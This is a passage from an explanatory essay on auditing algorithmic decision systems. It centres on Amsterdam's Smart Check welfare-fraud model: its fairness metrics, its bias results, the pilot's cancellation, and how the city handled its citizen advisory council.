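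An audit can lend its authority to a political choice, a danger Ragnedda and Ruiu call "bias laundering". They would add the test to existing reviews instead of creating a new regulator. They also want affected communities to influence a system's goals before anyone uses it. The EU's rights assessments, by contrast, encourage such participation only "where appropriate".

The test is better at exposing power than at limiting it. It has no passing score, and an auditor who finds that nobody can contest a decision has no authority to stop the system. An agency could answer every question honestly and change nothing. The answers would still help journalists, courts and elected officials, who have some power to act.

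### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried many of these procedures on one system. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) presents an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes unannounced, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and be right more often. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

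The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits. It deliberately left out gender, nationality and age. The city then had to define fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results on four measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who fares worse |
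|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people, out of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged people, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that are wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it thought concerned the efficiency of the predictions more than harm to vulnerable groups. As a rule of thumb, Ruf and Detyniecki's guide recommends equal precision for punitive decisions. An investigation is closer to a punishment than a benefit, and equal precision is the same as an equal false discovery rate, so the guide would favour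 the metric the city rejected. Careful reasoning could therefore lead to opposite answers for the same kind of decision. The city also admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so the guide's question about reliable outcomes might have led to demographic parity instead.

The city's measure can also be equal for both groups while the model flags blameless applicants in one group more often than in the other. The false positive share equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group with nothing to investigate. In the data behind the table, about 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of the others had nothing to investigate. If the city had brought both groups to a false positive share of 14%, the model would have flagged 26% of blameless Dutch applicants and 35% of blameless non-Dutch ones. A non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order could still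 have had good reason to complain after the city met its own definition.

The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team corrected this by reweighting the past cases used in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and it did the reverse among the remaining cases. The two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other people.

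When the county in the earlier example raised its cutoff for everyone, the gaps in detention, reliability and both error rates all narrowed. The impossibility proofs do not show that narrowing one gap always widens another, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs between measures as mathematically guaranteed.

Internal tests suggested that the corrected model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and in 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through it. But the model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Both biases were the reverse of the first model's.

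The model's cutoff was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain some of this. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the cutoff could have reduced the number of flags but would not necessarily have removed the bias. Part of the difference between men and women might also have been chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 61 women and 50 men, a gap of 22%, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and wanted about another year of testing.

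Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023, and caseworkers resumed screening applicants. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that returning to caseworkers was also a decision with a bias. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among its staff.

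### What consultation changed

Amsterdam's Participation Council, a group of 15 people including welfare recipients and advocates, advised the city on welfare policy. City employees first showed it the plan in autumn 2021, about two years after design work began. In response to the council's comments, the city cut the number of variables and dropped some that could introduce bias, such as age. But the members remained unconvinced after two more meetings. In March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

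The 3% figure supports the council's case, though not conclusively. If 48 of 1,600 applications were fraudulent, and a model caught them all while wrongly flagging 5% of the others, it would still flag 78 innocent people, so most of those flagged would have done nothing wrong. However, Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are presumably more common than fraud, and a low rate of fraud causes the same problem when caseworkers decide whom to flag.

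The city went ahead anyway. The Participation Council could advise the city but could not stop or delay the project. Elected members of the city council had little more influence. They learned of the pilot in March 2023, the month officials planned to start it, and the Green Party member Elisabeth IJmker said they were "being informed" and not asked to vote. Groot Wassink could refuse the model, and did so twenty months after the Participation Council's letter, but the people whose applications it would score could not.

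His reasons also differed from theirs. He said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot in which the algorithm showed enormous bias. The Participation Council had objected to the experiment as a whole, so better results might have kept the project going without answering the council's main complaint.

There is a case for giving such a council a veto. Its members represented the people who would suffer from the model's mistakes, and Anke van der Vliet, one of its longest-serving members, says the risk of discrimination was among their reasons for opposing the model. But some of the city's roughly 35,000 welfare recipients might have welcomed fewer investigations, and taxpayers had an interest too. A veto in 2022 would also have left the caseworkers in charge, a system that van der Vliet also considers discriminatory.

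A weaker power might have been enough. The city could have let the Participation Council force a public vote by the elected council, and required officials to answer the Participation Council's objections in writing. This would fit Narayanan's view that such disputes belong in democratic politics. IJmker similarly said that questions such as "What is bias?" were political or ethical and did not fit in a checklist.

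In January 2024, Amsterdam abolished the Participation Council. The reason given in the explanation attached to the City of Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) is that an evaluation had found the arrangement was not working properly. The explanation does not mention Smart Check, and nothing in it indicates that the city was punishing the council for its objections.

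A year later, the City of Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a successor with six to twelve members, appointed by the city executive. The executive must give the new council timely information and explicitly weigh any advice that arrives on time, normally within six weeks. It may ignore late advice, and the council cannot delay a project or force a vote. Former members of the old council cannot join. The city says this gives other people a turn, but it also excludes the people with the most experience of questioning an algorithm.

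### When participation serves as cover

An agency can benefit from consulting people even if it ignores what they say, because it can tell critics that it consulted them. Some of Amsterdam's own records support this concern. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* present Smart Check as an example of participation and credit the Participation Council with "valuable input" on its design and use. They mention that the city discontinued the algorithm but not that the council had asked it to. A reader would probably conclude that the council had supported the project. Yet the same guidelines tell officials to explain their decisions honestly, including those that go against what citizens wanted.

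The Dutch government's public Algorithm Register has a similar problem. Its *Researchworthiness* entry marks Smart Check as out of use but still lists the advantages the city claimed before the pilot, that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and is better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating. The entry's last update was in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot had undermined both claims. Readers can't retrieve the council's voice from either record, so both fail Bowker and Star's standard.

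But the evidence does not support dismissing the whole exercise as cover. The council's comments changed the model, and the city cancelled the project when the results were bad. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* notes that the city also let journalists follow its work. The city gave them the code and ran their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. An agency interested only in appearances would have had little reason to do that. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. IJmker and some colleagues would rather have spent the money on personal contact with residents.

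People asked to take part in such a project may be able to remove a harmful variable, but officials can cite their presence as approval. If they leave, as the Participation Council did after six months, they lose that influence and officials may cite them anyway. An agency could make the decision easier by stating at the outset whether the project can be cancelled and what evidence would lead to that. It could also let participants write their own statement for the public register and agree not to edit it. Van der Vliet still had her papers on Smart Check when reporters met her, but a welfare applicant who looked up the algorithm would not have known they existed.
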